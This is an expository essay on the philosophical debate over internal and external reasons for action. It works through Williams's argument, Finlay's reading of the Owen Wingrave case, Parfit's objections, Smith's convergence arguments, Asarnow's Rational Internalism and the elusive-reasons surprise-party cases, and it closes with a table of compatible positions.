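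Defenders of the sufficiency view reject the second premise. If a belief can move someone without help from a desire, the landlord's belief about the tenant's loss could move him whatever he now wants. They can still accept the first premise, as Korsgaard does when she requires that reasons be able to move people insofar as those people are rational. Defenders of the specific-desire view accept the second premise, so they must either accept the conclusion or find another fault in the argument.

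On the general-desire view, the second premise is true but the conclusion is harmless. If everyone who acts wants to do whatever there is reason to do, every reason can motivate them through that desire. But the desire can't be the source of the landlord's reasons, because it is only a desire to act on reasons he already has. Velleman's version is harder to classify because he bases reasons on an inclination, but one that every agent shares. He calls his position "fainthearted externalism", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a form of internalism.

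The argument also has a fault that doesn't depend on any of these views. A fact *could* motivate someone if it would motivate her under certain conditions, and the two premises need different conditions. The first premise is plausible if "could" has a weak sense, meaning only that the fact would motivate her if she were rational or virtuous. The tenant's loss meets this condition, since it would move a decent landlord. But in the same sense of "could", the second premise means that the loss would move a decent version of the landlord only if the actual landlord already has a suitable desire. That seems false, because lacking the desire may be what makes him indecent.

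The second premise is more plausible if "could" means that the landlord, with the attitudes he actually has, would be motivated to return the deposit in some possible circumstances. The first premise then implies that he has no reason to return it unless his existing attitudes could lead him to do so. Anyone who thinks callous people have reasons to be kind will reject that from the start.

### Owen Wingrave

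Williams uses the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because military service is a family tradition, but Owen hates everything about military life. On the standard reading, Williams holds that Owen has no such reason, since enlisting would serve none of his desires.

Stephen Finlay proposed a different reading of Williams in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. On this reading, Williams thinks that a reason for action is a kind of explanation of action. If we call the family tradition a reason for Owen to enlist, we are claiming that it would explain his motivation to enlist if he deliberated soundly, with no errors or ignorance and with full use of his imagination.

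Suppose Owen comes to believe his family. He is disposed to do what he thinks he has reason to do, so he enlists. Many critics have thought that such a case would refute Williams, because a belief in an external reason has moved someone. On Finlay's reading, Williams can grant that Owen's *belief that the tradition is a reason* moves him to enlist. The tradition itself still doesn't motivate him, and if it could do so only through that belief, it can't be what explains his enlisting. It therefore isn't a reason for him to enlist, and his belief is false.

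If this is right, Scanlon's account of motivation could be correct even if there are no external reasons. Judging that one has a reason might be enough to move any rational person, but that wouldn't make the judgement true. The argument also doesn't rely on the Humean theory of motivation, because it makes reasons depend on whatever in a person's psychology could explain what she does, including dispositions that aren't desires.

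The weakest part is the claim about what a reason is. An externalist can agree that reasons explain something, but say that they explain why an action would be good to do. This seems closer to what Owen would mean if he asked, "What reason is there to enlist?" He wants to hear something in favour of enlisting, so a prediction of what he would do after sound deliberation would be a strange answer.

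Finlay also argues that a rational agent responds voluntarily to her reasons, that voluntary behaviour aims at something, and that aiming at something involves a desire. Darwall could reply that recognising the reason produces the desire. An internalist may answer that nobody can desire things at will, so acting on the new desire wouldn't be a voluntary response to the reason. But when John sees wet streets and believes that it rained, he believes it for a reason without choosing to, so it is unclear why every response to a reason has to be voluntary.

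### Reasons for people who don't care

The British philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the Humean theory that reasons depend on desires. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone who knows he will later be in agony but has no desire to avoid it, even after informed and careful thought. The Humean theory implies that this man has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit found that incredible, because what agony is like seems to give anyone a reason to avoid it. Asarnow's *Rational Internalism* lists Parfit and Scanlon among philosophers who think facts about reasons can't be analysed in other terms.

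Parfit's man is hard to imagine, but other cases are more ordinary. Someone who will travel to Israel in six months, and will regret not knowing any Hebrew, seems to have a reason to study it now even if she doesn't yet care about that regret. Moral cases have attracted the most attention. Ordering a genocide is wrong for anyone, whatever he wants. If an act is wrong for someone, there is presumably a reason for him not to do it. But the Humean theory implies that he has such a reason only if refraining would serve one of his desires. Philippa Foot once denied that wrongdoers must have a reason to refrain, and Gilbert Harman made moral duties depend on what the agent is like. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce concluded that moral claims are systematically false. Many others reject the Humean theory instead.

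Schroeder, who defends the Humean theory, suggests that some actions might serve any desire a person could have, so that everyone has a reason to do them. But these actions are unlikely to include everything morality requires. A person might not serve any of her desires by keeping a promise to someone powerless to retaliate, or by confessing to a crime for which a court has already convicted someone else.

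Williams thought people who insist on external reasons are often bluffing. He later added that they may be hoping to make their claim true. If the landlord wants other people's respect, blaming him may give him a new reason to return the deposit. This describes attempts to shame him quite well. But if he turned out to be beyond shame, most people would think he was ignoring a reason, not that they had been wrong to think he had one.

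The Humean theory's main attraction is its simplicity. Ronnie has a reason to go to the party and Bradley doesn't, apparently because they want different things. If some reasons come from desires, it would be simpler if they all did. Externalists can answer that Ronnie's reason comes from the pleasure he would get, or that it comes from a more basic reason to do what one wants, and that this basic reason doesn't itself come from any desire.

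### Smith's search for reasons that everyone shares

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith tried to keep the link between reasons and desires while making moral reasons the same for everyone. On his account, what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if her desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Roughly, she would have to know the relevant facts and have a coherent and unified set of desires.

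Smith treats this improved self as an adviser rather than a model to copy. Gary Watson's example of a squash player shows why. The player has just lost and is so angry that he may hit the winner with his racquet if he crosses the court to shake hands. A fully rational player would shake hands, but he would advise his angry self to stay where he is.

People's improved selves would give everyone the same moral advice only if they shared the relevant desires. Smith argued in 1994 that their desires would converge. Joyce accepted much of Smith's account but rejected this claim, arguing that what people want after reflection depends on what they wanted before it.

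In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) called his 1994 defence of convergence a failure. He had expected people who argued carefully about ethics to reach the same beliefs about what is desirable, and to desire accordingly. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and still disagree, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But to identify those premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish. He had blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but now admits that he never showed how to recognise either without assuming what is desirable.

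Smith's new argument begins with what makes something good *as an agent*, much as parasites can be ranked by how well they live off their hosts. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and would still do so if his circumstances changed. If his reasons depend only on his own coherent desires, as Humeans think, his success is fragile, because his later desires may conflict with his present ones and other people may get in his way. His success would be more secure if every ideal agent had two further desires. One is for everyone to have the ability to learn how to get what they want and to get it. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Smith concludes that having these desires is part of being ideal, so everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere. Apart from that, on his view, people have reason to pursue whatever they want.

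Smith claims a more limited convergence here than he did in 1994, and he grants that the content and weight of the two reasons remain very vague. He also postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. The landlord could accept that agents would be more secure in a world of helpful agents and still ask why his indifference makes *him* a worse agent when he reliably gets what he wants. Enoch's shmagent, who is content not to be an agent in the special sense, raises a similar doubt.

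The argument is compatible with Smith's view of motivation, that a desire and a belief about means together explain every action. If the landlord's ideal self wants him to return the deposit, the landlord has a reason to return it, but he may have no desire that would move him to do so.

### From making sense to counting in favour

Asarnow also keeps the idea that a reason must be able to motivate, but understands "able" differently. Suppose a waiter pours a glass of water while believing that her customer is a celebrity. Her desire to fill the empty glass makes sense of her pouring, but the belief doesn't, even though it makes her hand tremble. Asarnow proposes that if a fact is a reason for someone to act, then recognising that fact would make sense of her acting. The fact can be a reason for her even if she would never recognise it or want to act on it. The emperor Caligula, who wanted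 to be cruel and would still have wanted to after reflection, can therefore have a reason not to torture people.

Asarnow calls this principle Rational Internalism and uses it against externalists who hold that a reason for an action is a fact that explains why the action would be good. To explain why reasons are fit to motivate people, these externalists would naturally add that states of mind make sense of an action when their contents, if true, would explain why it would be good. But when a woman looks at her watch because she wants to know the time, her desire and her belief about the watch make sense of what she does without explaining why it would be good. They would explain this only if it were always good to do what satisfies one's desires, which these externalists deny.

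One solution is that everyone who acts believes the action is good, and that this belief helps to cause it. Apparent exceptions include small children, people who idly sip water, and St Augustine, who claimed to have stolen pears only to be wicked. A second solution is that desiring to do something is a way of perceiving it as good. Against this, Asarnow supposes that stealing the pears really was good, and that this explains, without Augustine's knowing it, why he wanted to steal them. The theory then seems to imply that he stole them *because* it was good, although he was trying to be bad. A third solution allows actions to make sense either by seeming good or by serving a desire. This avoids the counterexamples but gives up on a single explanation.

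Asarnow prefers to explain both kinds of reason in terms of good reasoning. A fact is a normative reason for an action if good reasoning could lead from recognising it to an intention to act. States of mind make sense of an action if at least minimally good reasoning could lead from them to that intention. This works well for the woman with the watch. For the landlord, the result depends on whether good reasoning can ever lead from a true moral belief to an intention without a desire. Humeans and their opponents are likely to disagree about that too, so Asarnow's account doesn't settle their dispute. The argument also doesn't refute Parfit, who didn't analyse reasons in terms of goodness.

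### A party that the guest can't know about

Schroeder has a counterexample to the claim that a reason must be one the agent could act for. Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. His friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him, which seems to be a reason for him to go in. But he can't go in for that reason, because it is logically impossible to know about a surprise party and still be surprised by it. Better deliberation therefore wouldn't help him. Philosophers call reasons of this kind elusive.

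Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, defends the claim by loosening the requirements for acting for a reason. Suppose there is a party in the living room. LeTrain, whose judgement Nate trusts, tells him only that he has a reason to go in, and he goes. Sinclair argues that Nate acts for the reason that there is a party, because he wouldn't have gone in if there had been no party, and sound reasoning connects the party with what he did, even though LeTrain did some of that reasoning.

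Sinclair also considers Tate, who loves finding spider webs, but only on aimless walks. Her friend Loco knows that she drifts towards well-lit paths, so he lights the path to a glade full of webs and she wanders in. Sinclair thinks there is a case that even Tate acts for the reason that the webs are there. If reasons are for reasoning with, it may be enough that somebody reasons with them, as Loco does here.

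Rossi (2021), in *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint*, shows that Sinclair's wider account can have odd results. The night before a morning party, LeTrain wants to get Nate home to sleep, so he tells Nate that their Uber is going to another bar, and Nate gets in. On Sinclair's account, Nate gets in for the reason that the car will take him home, even though he believes that it won't. Rossi also imagines that a demon will injure someone unless the party surprises Nate within half an hour. LeTrain knows this and sends Nate in. If Nate acted for LeTrain's reason, he would seem to deserve moral credit for preventing an injury he knew nothing about.

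Rossi describes the original case more simply. The party is LeTrain's reason for giving the advice, and Nate acts on his belief that he has some reason to go in. This description seems right, and it also fits the woman who left work because a friend told her she had a good reason to go home.

Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever try to rescue the claim in another way. Nate can act for the reason that going in will promote whatever worthwhile end his friend has in mind. They argue that this is the same fact as that he will be pleasantly surprised, so if he acts for one he acts for the other. Rossi answers that what moves people depends on how they think of things. For example, Lois Lane may climb to a roof because Superman is there but not because Clark Kent is there, although they are the same man.

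Nate's case is therefore good evidence against the first premise of Williams's argument, but not against its conclusion. Going into the living room would serve a desire Nate has, so Schroeder can reject the premise and still accept the Humean theory of reasons. Smith's appeal to an adviser can also explain Nate's reason, since a better-informed Nate would want his unsuspecting self to walk in.

### Which views fit together

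Externalists about reasons can accept the Humean theory of motivation, but only if they reject the claim that a reason must be able to move the agent as she actually is. The table sets out this combination and five other consistent ones.

| What moves people | What their reasons depend on | An example | What a defender must accept or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only desires, guided by beliefs | Their own desires | Williams, on the standard reading | The landlord may have no reason to return the deposit |
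| Only desires, guided by beliefs | What every ideal agent would want | Smith, on moral reasons | All ideal agents share some desires |
| Only desires, guided by beliefs | Nothing about their motivation | A Humean about motivation who agrees with Parfit about reasons | Some reasons may be unable to move some people |
| Judgements about reasons can be enough | What would move a rational agent | Korsgaard | Being rational is more than being moved by one's reasons |
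| Judgements about reasons can be enough | Nothing about their motivation | Scanlon | Such judgements can move people without a desire |
| Judgements about reasons can be enough | Their own desires and dispositions | A view open to Williams, on Finlay's reading | A false belief about reasons can move someone just as a true one can |

The third combination describes the landlord quite naturally, though it may look unstable. His tenant's loss is a reason to return the money, and he lacks the desire that would make him act on it. If Sinhababu is right that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones, there may be no way to argue the landlord into returning the money. Some philosophers will object that a reason is idle if nobody could get him to act on it. But telling Nate about his party would also be useless, and the party still seems to be a reason for him to go in.
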